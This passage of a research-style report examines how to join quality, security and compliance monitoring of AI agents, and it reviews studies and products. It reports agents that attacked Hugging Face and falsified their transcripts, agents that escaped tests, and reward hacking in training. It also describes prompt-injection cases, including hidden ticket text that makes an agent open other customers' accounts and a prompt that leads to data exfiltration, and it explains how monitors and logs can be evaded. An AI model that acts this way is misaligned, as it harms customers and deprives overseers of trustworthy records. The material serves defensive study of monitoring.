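The reports on Hugging Face start from a known attack and work backward to the anomalies that preceded it. They can suggest how often attacks cause anomalies. Estimating what share of anomalies come from attacks requires a collection of anomalies whose causes are known, which these reports don't provide.

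*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which an agent or a related program overran its budget. All come from public issue trackers, where users and developers report software problems. Khan also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit and admissions by developers that none exists, and sorts all 110 by cause.

| Cause | Entries, of 110 |
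|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growth in the text sent to the model | 13 |
| Growth in storage | 13 |
| No proper spending limit | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other non-text input | 6 |

All of these are faults in software or its design. Every entry has a main cause from this list, so by Khan's classification none of the 63 confirmed overruns was an attack. Khan does not give separate counts for those 63. A second person who sorted the entries agreed only moderately with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The count for each cause is therefore rough, but the two people disagreed about which of these faults applied.

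The way Khan searched partly explains the absence of attacks. The search terms included "cost", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and the projects were popular open-source ones. Users might report a suspected attack to the developers privately instead of posting about it publicly. If they didn't suspect an attack, they would report a bug, and the developers would probably treat it as one.

To check whether the search terms had produced the pattern, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems. One person read 186 of their 3,461 issues and found relevant cases in 12 projects. The four main causes appeared again, along with a new one, also ordinary, related to limits on how often a program may call a model.

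None of the 63 overruns in the catalogue was an attack, but even if they were a random sample, the true share of attacks could be as high as about 5%. At the retailer's rate of one attack per 400 quality alarms, a researcher would need about 400 cases to expect a single attack. The catalogue is therefore consistent with the earlier calculation that most such alarms are false, but it is too small to distinguish a share of 0.25% from one of 4%.

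The cases also show that an ordinary fault can easily look like an attack. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in how the program shortened its accumulated text. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. In another case, a component that monitored an agent's work caused the anomaly itself by using up to 2 million tokens in a single model call. An engineer who saw only the total could not have distinguished these faults from experimental attacks designed to inflate bills.

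Nobody in the catalogue's cases prevented the overrun before a user had paid for it. Developers often repaired the fault within a day or two of a report, because the software that caused it also held the records needed to explain it. In these cases, a connection to the security channel would mainly have helped rule out an attack.

### Attacks missing from the record

Incident reports also omit every attack that nobody noticed, which makes them a poor guide to how well each channel detects attacks. Suppose the retailer suffers 100 attacks in a year. The quality channel exposes 5, the security channel exposes 10 others, and 85 go unnoticed. Reports can cover only the 15 known attacks:

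P(quality noticed first | somebody noticed) = 5 / 15 = 33%

P(quality noticed first) = 5 / 100 = 5%

Because the reports leave out attacks that went unnoticed, a reader would conclude that quality monitoring reveals a third of attacks, when it reveals one in 20. The reports would be the same if 985 attacks had gone unnoticed instead of 85.

People are more likely to write about a 75-cent discrepancy that leads to a spy than about an intrusion that a routine security alert stopped, so attacks first noticed through quality data are probably overrepresented among famous cases. Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. In this case, Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI discovered its own part in it.

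OpenAI could easily have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned a different set of actions, and no alert listed in OpenAI's timeline was about the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone that day, linking the attack to OpenAI might have depended on the package store's name in Hugging Face's records. According to the same report, agents also used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this incident to the July attack, and it might never have become public without the investigation that followed the attack.

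METR has documented 44 incidents in which large companies' agents escaped from a test environment, falsified their results or did something their users did not want. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. This would make the record depend less on publicity and on what companies choose to disclose, but it would still include only incidents that somebody noticed.

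When two channels search for attacks separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose the quality channel finds 20 attacks and the security channel finds 30, including 6 of those 20, or 30%. If the two channels are independent, the security channel probably found about 30% of all attacks, so the total is about 100. Together the channels found 44, which leaves about 56 that both missed. This estimate is too low if both channels tend to miss the same hard-to-detect attacks, as they probably would. Incident reports rarely allow this calculation because they tend to record only which channel noticed first, not whether another noticed independently.

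A more direct method is to search old runs that raised no alarm. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of agents in millions of past runs. It found new ways the models had cheated during training, and cheating had become more common as training went on. In one run, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and the training system rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI could find such runs only because it had kept their content. The retailer had content capture off, so it could not search its past runs this way.

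## Integrated systems that have been built, and what was measured

OpenAI took nine days from the first data extraction to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, partly because each company held records that the other needed. Several groups have built systems that link records automatically, during a run or soon after it. Few have measured whether this helps catch more attacks.

### AgentSight: model traffic and system actions

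*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that links the text an agent exchanges with its model to a record of what the agent's programs do on the machine during the same run. An ordinary trace may show a shell command as a single successful step, while an operating-system log shows that a program wrote to a file but not why.

AgentSight observes the agent from outside, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system (the kernel). One program attaches to encryption libraries such as OpenSSL and copies each prompt before encryption and each reply after decryption. Replies often arrive in pieces, which AgentSight puts back together.

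A second program records events such as process starts, file opens and new network connections. It follows the agent's process and all its descendants, and discards events from other processes before they leave the kernel.

AgentSight then links the two records in three ways:

- It traces each process back to the agent that started it.
- It looks for actions that closely follow a model's reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
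- It searches later system calls for file names, web addresses and commands that appeared in the reply.

Finally, AgentSight turns the linked events into a log and sends it to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

These links do not definitively establish cause and effect, although Zheng and colleagues claim they do. If an agent runs several commands at once, the time window may connect an action to the wrong reply. An agent could also ask a scheduling service to run a command an hour later. That command would fall outside the window, and AgentSight might discard it because its process did not descend from the agent.

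For the support run, AgentSight would capture the hidden line when the program sent the ticket to the model, and the three lookup requests in the model's reply. But the kernel events might show little more than database traffic, so joining them to the text would add little. AgentSight is more useful for an agent with a code shell.

To measure AgentSight's overhead, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, examining a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer. The overhead of less than 3% that they report is the average of these figures. The 4.9% increase was about one second on a 23-second task. A model's response time can easily vary by a second, so three runs are too few to measure such a small difference well. The figures cover only running time,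 not the second model's fees.

In the first of three case studies by Zheng and colleagues, an agent had to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.

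In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use and passed the trace to the second model, which identified the loop. This is a small working example of a quality alarm triggering an inspection.

In the third case, six coding agents worked on the same project. Some had to wait or retry their work because another agent had locked a file. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles would save time and tokens, but they did not test this.

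The same instrument therefore helped diagnose one security problem and two quality problems. But case studies don't provide a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and all three runs contained a problem. The second model might describe a harmless build as an attack just as confidently. It also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a hidden instruction in that text could target it too.

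Later work has continued in this direction. *Agent-Warden* (2026), for example, uses eBPF to track the links between an agent's processes and files.

### Microsoft and IBM: shared information in separate products

AgentSight needs access to the machine that runs the agent. A company that uses agents hosted by a software vendor may not have this access, so it depends on the records the vendor chooses to link.

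Microsoft announced in May 2026 that Agent 365 was generally available, at $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents. General availability covers agents that act for a user and agents that work in the background with their own permissions. One of Microsoft's examples of the second kind sorts support tickets, much like the retailer's agent.

Agent 365 links Microsoft's products mainly through the agent's identity. According to Microsoft, Entra, its identity product, keeps an inventory of agents and controls their access. An analyst who receives a Defender alert about the support agent can look for the same agent in Purview, although the two products still have separate portals. But the retailer's agent runs thousands of times a day under the same identity, so the analyst would still need a trace identifier or ticket number to find the run with the hidden line.

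*Security as the core primitive* (Oberoi, 2025) describes two Microsoft products that combine more information. One, the Security Dashboard for AI, was not yet available when the paper was written. It brings together signals from Defender, Entra and Purview for security leaders. In the paper's example, Purview flags an agent for sharing too much sensitive data, and the dashboard adds findings from Entra and Defender on the same agent.

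Foundry Control Plane, a product for developers that was then in preview, puts Defender's alerts and Purview's controls alongside checks on whether an agent keeps to its task. This comes closer to joining quality with security, because the people who would investigate an agent's poor choice of tools could also see a security alert. Oberoi claims that both products correlate signals, but does not explain the rule they use or report how often the result is right.

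IBM joins records at the point where a company approves an agent. Its product watsonx.governance keeps a risk record for each use of AI, and IBM describes an integration that places findings from its security product, Guardium AI Security, next to that record. A compliance officer can see serious weaknesses, penetration test dates and the number of attacks Guardium blocked. The support run would probably not appear in these findings, since its input check allowed the ticket.

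IBM also describes a monitor that sends an alert when an agent's behaviour or performance crosses a threshold. IBM says this monitor will come in "upcoming releases", although it begins the announcement by telling customers that they can now see what their agents are doing.

| Design | Described as available | In preview or announced | Claimed without measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365, May 2026 | Shared agent identities; separate portals with a central overview; network controls for some agents | An inventory of agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds; blocking of harmful actions by coding agents on employees' computers | Scaling the use of agents while keeping control and security |
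| IBM watsonx.governance | Guardium's findings beside the risk record | Monitoring of agents in production, with alerts | Faster approvals and a single source of truth |

The documents describe which information each company intends to show to which staff. They give no detection rates, false-positive rates or investigation times, so a buyer cannot tell whether the combined information reveals attacks that the separate products miss.

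### A deployment at Uber

Uber's paper *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentic AI Detection and Response, which the company had run on employees' MacBooks for more than ten months. The system had reached over 7,200 computers and processed more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

A small program on each computer reads the files that coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code store locally, and reconstructs the user's prompt, the model's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. It also records which software packages are installed.

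A language model then screens each session and clears the plainly harmless ones. A second, more expensive model investigates the rest. It can look up the source code of the tools involved, a collection of known attack methods, and the company's policies. ADR therefore combines security evidence with compliance rules, but its description includes no alarms for cost, speed or correctness.

Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true and 49% to be false. The other 17% were true but not malicious, and came mainly from the company's own security testers. The share of true alerts is far higher than at the hypothetical retailer, where fewer than 1 in 100 security alerts are true. The most frequent true alerts were about passwords, keys and other credentials, and ADR found hundreds that people had accidentally shared outside the company. Such mistakes are much more common than attacks, which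 probably explains the difference.

Li and colleagues describe two attacks in detail, both of which were exercises. They do not say how many alerts analysts received or estimate how many real attacks ADR missed, so the deployment provides a measure of precision but no detection rate.

Many false alerts came from sessions with a lot of context, such as when an agent analysed a large codebase. These sessions would also tend to use many tokens, so if Uber added a cost alarm, it would probably raise some of the same false alerts.

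The program on each computer also runs only once an hour, so credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a simple check that searches prompts for credential-like text before they reach the coding assistant's model. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials (97.2%). The check works because many credentials have recognisable patterns, unlike the hidden instruction in the support run.

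Li and colleagues also built a benchmark with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones. ADR detected 28 of the malicious tasks (67%) and flagged none of the harmless ones. Three other detectors each found 8 to 17 malicious tasks and flagged 30 to 40 harmless ones. Because the benchmark had only 260 harmless tasks, ADR's actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.15%, which would produce about 115 false alerts a day at Uber's volume. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR detected all 38 attacks but flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks.

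The most relevant experiment for integrated monitoring removed one of ADR's sources of information at a time. ADR detected 67% of attacks with every source, 57% without access to source code, and 59% without the collection of known attacks. The reported scores also imply that removing access to source code raised the number of false alarms from zero to five. Each drop in detection amounts to only about four attacks, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

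Removing the policies barely changed the detection rate, which was 68% without them. Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in the benchmark broke obvious security rules, so the model could recognise them without consulting a policy. This is evidence that adding more records doesn't always improve detection. Policies might still help detect an action that looks reasonable but breaks a rule specific to one company.

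Uber keeps the session data for 13 months and lets only security staff read it. The records are joined, but an engineer investigating an expensive session would have to ask the security team what happened.

### Prototypes that combine drift, authorisation and policy

Research prototypes use quality data more directly. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework developed at the bank Barclays that sends every event in a run to several monitors. One checks whether the agent's permissions still fit its current goal. Another checks sequences of actions against policy, such as a rule that a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds.

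A third monitor detects drift, a change in the agent's behaviour while its goal stays the same. It compares the agent's choice of tools, response times and use of resources with those in earlier runs with the same goal. MI9 treats drift as a reason for closer attention, not as proof of a violation. Persistent drift can lead to a review of the agent's permissions, so a quality signal can affect a security decision. If the risk is high enough, MI9 can withdraw tools or move the agent to an environment where tool calls have no real effect.

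The policy monitor depends on records arriving in time. Wang and colleagues claim that late records may cause it to miss violations but never to report false ones. Their example seems to contradict this. If the record of a manager's approval arrived after the 60-second limit, the monitor would report the approval as missing even though the manager had given it.

In a test on 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. OpenTelemetry combined with a policy engine detected 93.98%, and LangSmith, a commercial tracing product, detected 68.52% with the same engine. However, Gemini models invented the scenarios, wrote the monitoring logs and scored the results. The test is therefore weak evidence of how MI9 would perform on a working agent.

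MI9 also received events about the agent's reasoning that the other systems did not use, so its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from joining the monitors. Its reported false-positive rate is the share of its claimed detections that were false alarms, so it does not measure how often MI9 would flag harmless runs. MI9 stopped only 58% of attempted violations, although it detected nearly all of them.

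Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give policies on sequences a general form:

P(violation) = f(agent, steps so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

The retailer might allow a second account lookup only if the customer had asked about two accounts. A check that receives only the `get_account` call could not apply this rule. Kaptein and colleagues still list the calibration of these risks as an open problem, so a company can't assume that 20% of actions scored at 20% will be violations.

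*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports results for a monitor that uses a run's current state to estimate where the run is heading. On 72 test runs, it detected 36 of 38 violations, wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs, and gave an average warning of 3.7 steps. A language-model judge in the same test did worse, catching 53% of violations and flagging 38% of safe runs. But the monitor's likelihood ratio is only about 8, and at the retailer it would produce nearly 12,000 false alerts a day.

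*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), which describes a system called RiskGate, lists reductions in drift of 52% to 82%. These figures come from another researcher's simulation of 847 workflows, not from tests of RiskGate.

### Two records of the same sessions

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, come closest to comparing joined and separate monitoring. Much as AgentSight does, they made two records of a coding agent's sessions, 4,047 in all: an application record of the prompt, the available tools and the agent's transcript, and a kernel record of what its processes did, such as opening files and making connections. They then tested ten detectors on each record alone and on both together.

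Some of the application data, such as the number of tool calls and errors, would also appear on a quality dashboard. The data did not include token counts, cost or correctness.

How much joining the records helped depended on the type of attack. The table gives average AUROCs across the ten detectors for three of the twelve attack types, all of which also occurred in the data used to train or prompt the detectors.

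| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data by writing it to a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting a misleading reference in text the agent retrieves | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In the first attack, neither the theft nor the log entry appeared in the agent's transcript, but the kernel record alone was enough to detect the attack. The second attack changed text but caused no distinctive activity on the machine. Only the third left weak signs in both the transcript and the kernel record, and these became much clearer when the detectors used the two together. That result comes from just 29 attacked sessions.

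King and colleagues also tested the detectors on attack families they had left out of the training data. XGBoost's AUROC was 0.703 with the application record, 0.750 with the kernel record and 0.850 with both. If its scores for harmless sessions and for attacks follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 2% of harmless sessions would catch about 10%, 14% and 28% of attacks respectively. Joining the records would catch about double the number of attacks caught with the kernel record alone, but the retailer would still have about 2,000 false alerts a day.

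Seven of the ten detectors did best on the unseen attacks when given both records. But the highest score overall, 0.922, came from a small language model given only the kernel record. The same model scored 0.791 with both records, so additional data can make a detector worse.

King and colleagues avoided the problem of matching records by giving each session its own container, an isolated environment with its own recorder. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events went into the wrong session's log. This method does not cover an agent that runs continuously and handles many requests, as the retailer's might.

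Two features of the test may make detection look easier than it is. About 37% of the sessions used for scoring were attacks. King and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if its effect was visible in at least one of the two records, so a harmful attack that left no trace in either could not be a positive example.

A detector can also learn patterns specific to one agent's software. When King and colleagues applied their detectors to a different agent, one detector's AUROC fell to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files, which the original software always created and the new software often did not.

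### A test of joined against separate monitoring

No published study appears to compare monitoring quality, security and compliance separately with monitoring them together on the same runs. King and colleagues studied two records that a security team might use, without limiting the number of alerts. They compared the joined record with each record alone, but a company with separate teams already has people reading both.

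A better test could use 100,000 harmless runs and 400 planted attacks, with data from all three channels and a shared trace identifier for each run. Attacks would not have to be as rare as they are in practice, because the detection rate at a given threshold does not depend on the base rate. Researchers would compare five arrangements:

- quality monitoring alone
- security monitoring alone
- compliance monitoring alone
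- all three separately, with the alerts divided among them
- all three joined, with one ranking of runs

Each arrangement was limited to 25 alerts per 100,000 harmless runs, about one analyst's daily workload in the earlier example. Without this limit, a joined system could catch more attacks simply by raising more alerts. The fourth arrangement is the fairest comparison for joined monitoring because it uses the same data and the same amount of analysts' time.

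If the harmless runs came from real traffic, a few might contain unnoticed attacks, about 10 in 100,000 at the retailer's base rate. A good detector would rank these near the top and use up part of its alert limit. Reviewers would therefore have to read the 25 highest-ranked runs from each arrangement and remove any real attacks before setting the threshold.

The detectors should face tasks and types of attack that were absent from their training data. The planted attacks should also differ in where they leave evidence:

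| Where the attack leaves evidence | Example | Arrangement that should do best |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | A tool returns very long results to run up the bill | Quality alone |
| Security only | A script sends a file to a forbidden address at no extra cost | Security alone |
| Compliance only | An agent uses valid access for a purpose that policy forbids | Compliance alone |
| Weakly in two channels | The support run | Joined |
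| None | The wrong-order variation, with no record of the order number | None |

For the first three groups, an integrated system may do worse than the right channel alone, since irrelevant data can push an attack down the ranking. But a company does not know in advance which kind of attack it will face, so the total across all groups matters too. The last group is a control. If any arrangement catches many of these attacks, it has probably learned to recognise how the researchers planted them.

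Because every arrangement would see the same 400 attacks, researchers could count the attacks that one arrangement caught and another missed. If the joined system caught 80 attacks that the separate channels missed, and missed 40 that they caught, its detection rate would be 10 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

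## Design rules for joining the channels, and reasons to keep some separation

Until somebody runs such a test, a company that wants to join its monitoring channels has to choose a design on weaker evidence. Draft standards, vendors' specifications and research papers propose rules for what an agent's records should contain and who should act on them. They support these rules with arguments and examples, not measured detection rates, and each rule has a drawback.

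### The same identifiers in every record

An analyst needs a shared identifier to match the retailer's trace with its database log. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires that shared trace or session identifiers link events from different components. A record should also identify the agent, so that an investigator can find its other runs. It should identify the customer, to show whose account the agent had a reason to open, and name the employee who answers for the agent, so that the investigator knows whom to call.

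Current formats cover this unevenly. OpenTelemetry's fields for creating an agent include the agent's identifier, name and version, but not the person responsible for it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that requires the agent's identity. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed. The August 2026 version still says the EU AI Act's logging duty starts in August 2026, although the EU had already postponed it.

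Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend authenticating each user and limiting what the agent may do based on who the user is. If the retailer's agent had only the customer's permissions while answering her, the database would block access to the three strangers' accounts. It would also block the lookup in the wrong-order variation, which doesn't show up in the quality data. Knowing the user's identity would then help prevent the attack, which is better than explaining it afterwards. But some agents need wider access, such as one that compares many customers' orders to find fraud.

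The program around the model, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, should add the identifiers. If the agent supplies them, a hijacked agent could label its lookups with another run's identifier and send the investigation to the wrong ticket. The identifiers should also be random, because an email address in every log would let anyone with access to one log follow a customer through all of them.

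### Formats that engineers and security analysts can both read

Engineers and security analysts use different event formats, so a shared identifier may end up in fields that one team's tools do not search. A common format would solve this, but none is finished.

OpenTelemetry as a whole is mature, but its conventions for generative AI are at an earlier stage. According to Kovrr, which sells tools for managing cyber and AI risk, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation graduated the project in May 2026 after an independent security audit. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and that they had no official release as of 21 August.

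OpenTelemetry's conventions are easy to adopt. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that a developer can record calls through OpenAI's Python library by adding one line of code. Keeping the records consistent is harder, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software to keep their old version of the conventions as the default and offer the latest experimental version as an option. Two of the retailer's agents could therefore follow this guidance and still use different field names, and a search written for one would miss the other's runs.

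Many security products use the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which sorts events into numbered classes with standard fields. A SIEM can then apply one rule to events from many vendors. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* maps an agent's actions to class 6003, which covers calls to a program's interface. Its examples include a customer-service agent that queries a database, much like the support agent, and they show how much a translation can lose:

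- The agent fills the field for the user, and no human appears in the record.
- The tool's arguments go into a section for data without a standard field, so a SIEM rule that reads only standard fields would ignore them.
- The database query has a question mark in place of the customer's number, so an analyst could not tell whose record the agent opened.
- There are no token counts or costs, so the support run's extra 4,100 tokens would not reach the SIEM.
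- A trace identifier appears only in the example in which one agent delegates work to another.

Implementers could fill most of these gaps, but they might do so in different ways. Even the two database examples put the tool's name in different places.

The mapping is part of OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, which builds on OpenTelemetry and OCSF. OWASP still labels the standard a work in progress. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had also received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. ACS defines hooks, which are points in an agent's work where outside software can apply a policy. According to a copy of the project's README (*Agent Control Standard*), the public preview defines how to express ACS events in OpenTelemetry and OCSF, but the software to translate them is planned for the next version.

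Support for ACS does not guarantee useful records either. Pillar Security, a vendor that contributed to the standard, explains that a simple deployment can implement only the small mandatory core and omit the observability layer. Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification is also abbreviated to ACS. Arize says Microsoft built it on OpenInference, a telemetry convention that Arize created. A buyer who sees "ACS" in a product description therefore has to ask which ACS the product supports and what the product records.

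The retailer could leave each team's records as they are and translate only the identifiers, time, tool, outcome and token count for the SIEM, instead of waiting for a single format. A change to a team's format or the SIEM's could break the translation without anyone noticing, so the engineers should regularly send a known test run through it and check that every field arrives.

### Content in a restricted store

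OpenTelemetry advises keeping content in a separate store, which protects customers, but its conventions don't yet define a common format for the reference that links the content to a span. A SIEM may therefore be unable to follow a link that the engineers' own tool can open.

The upload mechanism can also store more content than a privacy officer expects. OpenTelemetry recommends that, once a developer has configured it, the mechanism should run for every model call, even if sampling later drops the trace, and regardless of the settings that put content on spans. A company that keeps 1% of its traces and has switched those settings off could still be storing the content of every run. This helps an investigator who needs an old ticket, but only if the stored content carries its own run identifier, since the trace may be gone.

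Some designs store hashes, which act as fingerprints of the text, instead of the text itself. Sharif's draft, published by the IETF, does this for inputs and outputs to protect privacy. Hashing protects short values poorly. If order numbers have six digits, there are only a million of them, and an ordinary computer can calculate every hash in about a second and find the one that matches the log. The retailer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and keeping the key away from people who read the logs.

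Engineers often don't need the content. A program inside the restricted store could compare the accounts the agent opened with the customer who asked, and return only "three of three do not match". An engineer would learn that the run needs a security analyst without learning anything about the three account holders.

### Logs that the agent cannot alter

Investigators found small falsifications in some transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a record that an agent can edit is weak evidence about that agent. Microsoft's specification and Sharif's draft both use hash chains to reveal changes. Each record's fingerprint is calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint of the record before it:

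h(n) = SHA-256(record n, h(n − 1))

If an intruder changes record 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate record 6's fingerprint. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recalculate every later fingerprint, which is quick for anyone who can write to the whole log. So the chain is useful only if the latest fingerprint is regularly copied to a place the intruder cannot reach. The copy also reveals whether someone has deleted records from the end of the log, since the shortened chain would otherwise look valid.

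A chain also can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it. IETF's *VOLT Protocol* (2026), another draft for agent logs, warns that an attacker who controls the recorder can produce a consistent but invented trace. The recorder should therefore run outside the agent, with credentials that the agent does not have. In *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a separate layer carries the agent's interactions with tools, data and other agents, and produces the audit events itself. An agent with a code shell could still act without going through this layer, so the operating system's log remains useful.

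None of this would have exposed the support run, because its records were all accurate. A perfect hash chain would only have confirmed that the agent opened the three accounts.

### A check for unexplained anomalies

The earlier two-stage calculation suggests that an anomaly without a known explanation should open a check of the same run in the other channels. This rule should apply whichever channel the anomaly appears in. A compliance officer who finds an access without a purpose should be able to trigger a search of the trace, just as an engineer who finds an expensive run can trigger a search of the database log.

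A slow order database explains a long run if other runs slowed down at the same time. "The agent chose the wrong tool" only describes the support run, because it leaves out why the agent chose that tool. Busy engineers will tend to accept such descriptions, so the retailer should write down which explanations are enough to close a case and inspect a random sample of closed cases.

The checks also need a daily limit, which an attacker could use up by sending hundreds of expensive but harmless tickets. If the retailer selects at random from all the day's anomalies instead of taking the earliest, the attacker can lower the chance of an inspection but not eliminate it.

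### A named person who may stop the agent

Workshop participants told NIST that they often did not know who had the power to act on a finding. The remedy is to name someone for each shift who can stop the agent without asking the product's owner. Existing designs mostly have people approve actions in advance. Microsoft's specification includes an "escalate" decision, which holds an action until a person approves it, and Luo and Leon-Garcia include checkpoints where the application pauses for a person. Neither would help with an action that no policy had marked as risky, like the account lookups, so the person on duty also needs to be able to intervene in work already under way.

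If an agent handles 100,000 runs a day, stopping it for 30 minutes would leave about 2,100 customers waiting, and people who have caused a few needless stops may hesitate to order another. A narrower stop is often enough. Ordinary refund questions don't require `get_account`, so the person on duty could withdraw that tool and let the agent continue to look up orders.

The support run ended too quickly for anyone to interrupt it, so the power to stop a run matters for the next ticket with the same hidden line. For actions that wait for approval, Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting the request if nobody answers in time, and requiring more than one approver so that one person's mistake is not enough to let a bad action through.

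### The case for keeping the channels apart

If all three channels depend on one pipeline, they can all fail together. Suppose each monitoring system is down 1% of the time. With one shared system, the retailer has no monitoring for about 88 hours a year. With three systems that fail independently, it has none for about 32 seconds a year, although at least one is down for about 260 hours. Real systems are less independent, since all three may run in the same cloud account. Even so, most failures that would stop all monitoring in a shared system would stop only part of it if the systems were separate.

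An attacker can also target the part the channels share. Errico and colleagues, all three of whom work for companies that sell security or compliance products, recommend a gateway as a single enforcement point for an agent's tools. That gateway would be an attractive target, because whoever controlled it could approve actions and edit the records of them. They mention a popular connector, with more than 437,000 downloads, that could let a malicious server run code on the user's computer. OpenAI's package store, which agents used to get into the network, is a closer example.

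Joining logs also concentrates personal data. The trace shows that the agent opened some accounts, the database log shows whose they were, and the ticket shows what a customer wrote. Combined, these records form a detailed history of a person's dealings with the retailer. A single stolen password might be enough to read that history, and the resulting leak could be worse than the attack the joined system was meant to detect.

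The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. This can conflict with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping high-risk systems' logs. The conflict is harder to manage in a joined system with a single retention period, because the longest required period then tends to apply to everything. The retailer might need to keep its recruitment agent's logs for six months, but this is no reason to keep refund tickets for that long.

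Keeping some parts of a record longer than others would reduce the conflict. The retailer could keep identifiers, tool names and keyed fingerprints for six months, delete its copy of the content after 30 days, and pause deletion for a run under investigation. Deleting a record breaks a hash chain, but if the chain contains only the fingerprint of the content, the retailer can delete the text and leave the chain intact.

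Another objection is that a team with a promised release date may discount an alert that would delay the agent, especially a weak alert with several innocent explanations. A separate security team has less to lose from a delay. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with agents. OpenAI's decision to continue an evaluation after the June security alert may be an example, but the company gave no reason for it. However, a separate security team that never has to answer customers may stop agents too readily.

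Finally, joined systems tend to accumulate alarms, because every added check brings some false ones. A separate team knows its own false alarms well, but an analyst who receives cost alerts from an unfamiliar agent has to learn what is normal for that agent before dismissing any of them, and may start to ignore them all.

### Three arrangements

These objections apply mainly to putting everything in one system under one team, which goes further than joining the records.

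| | Fully separate | Separate teams, joinable records | One team, one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the support run | An engineer has to persuade two other teams to search, perhaps without a shared identifier | A program joins the records, and a security analyst opens the ticket | One person can open every record |
| Failure or attack | Usually affects one channel | May stop the joining, while each channel continues | Can disable or corrupt all three |
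| Personal data | Each team sees its own part | Programs compare the parts, and few people see content | A single account may expose everything |
| False alarms | Each team handles its own | A limited number pass between teams | All compete in one queue |
| Stopping the agent | Unclear if the evidence is split | A named person outside the delivery team | Fast, but the same manager may be responsible for delivery |

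For a company the size of the retailer, separate teams with joinable records seem the best choice. This arrangement keeps most of the protection that separation offers, and the teams can share just a set of identifiers, a program that runs the checks and a rule about who receives the results. Each team should keep its own original logs, so that an attacker who corrupts the joined copy does not destroy the evidence.

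This arrangement can fail through neglect. Three teams have to maintain identifiers that each rarely needs, and if one team stops, the lapse may go unnoticed until an investigation fails. A planted attack every few months would test whether the link still works.

A start-up with four engineers cannot staff three teams, so it can reasonably use one system if somebody outside the product's management can stop the agent. Full separation makes sense when one channel holds data that the other teams are never allowed to see, such as a hospital's patient records. Even then, the teams could exchange yes-or-no answers about a run.

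### The support run under these rules

Suppose the retailer had joinable records on the day of the support run, but had not limited the agent to each customer's permissions. The joined record, with invented identifiers, would look like this:

```
run 7f3a  requested by customer 4410   agent support-agent v12
├─ quality    9,500 tokens in, usual 5,400; three extra tool calls
├─ guardrail  input check, policy v7: allow
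├─ database   read account 2207
├─ database   read account 5813
├─ database   read account 9046
└─ content    ticket 31877 (restricted)
```

The quality alarm goes off after the agent has replied. A program first looks for an ordinary explanation. Other runs were not slow at the time, and the ticket was not especially long, since reading it added only 700 tokens to the input. The input grew most after the three lookups, so the program uses the run's identifier to find them in the database log.

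Given that log, the expensive run may also be a security incident, because customer 4410 made the request and none of the three accounts is hers.

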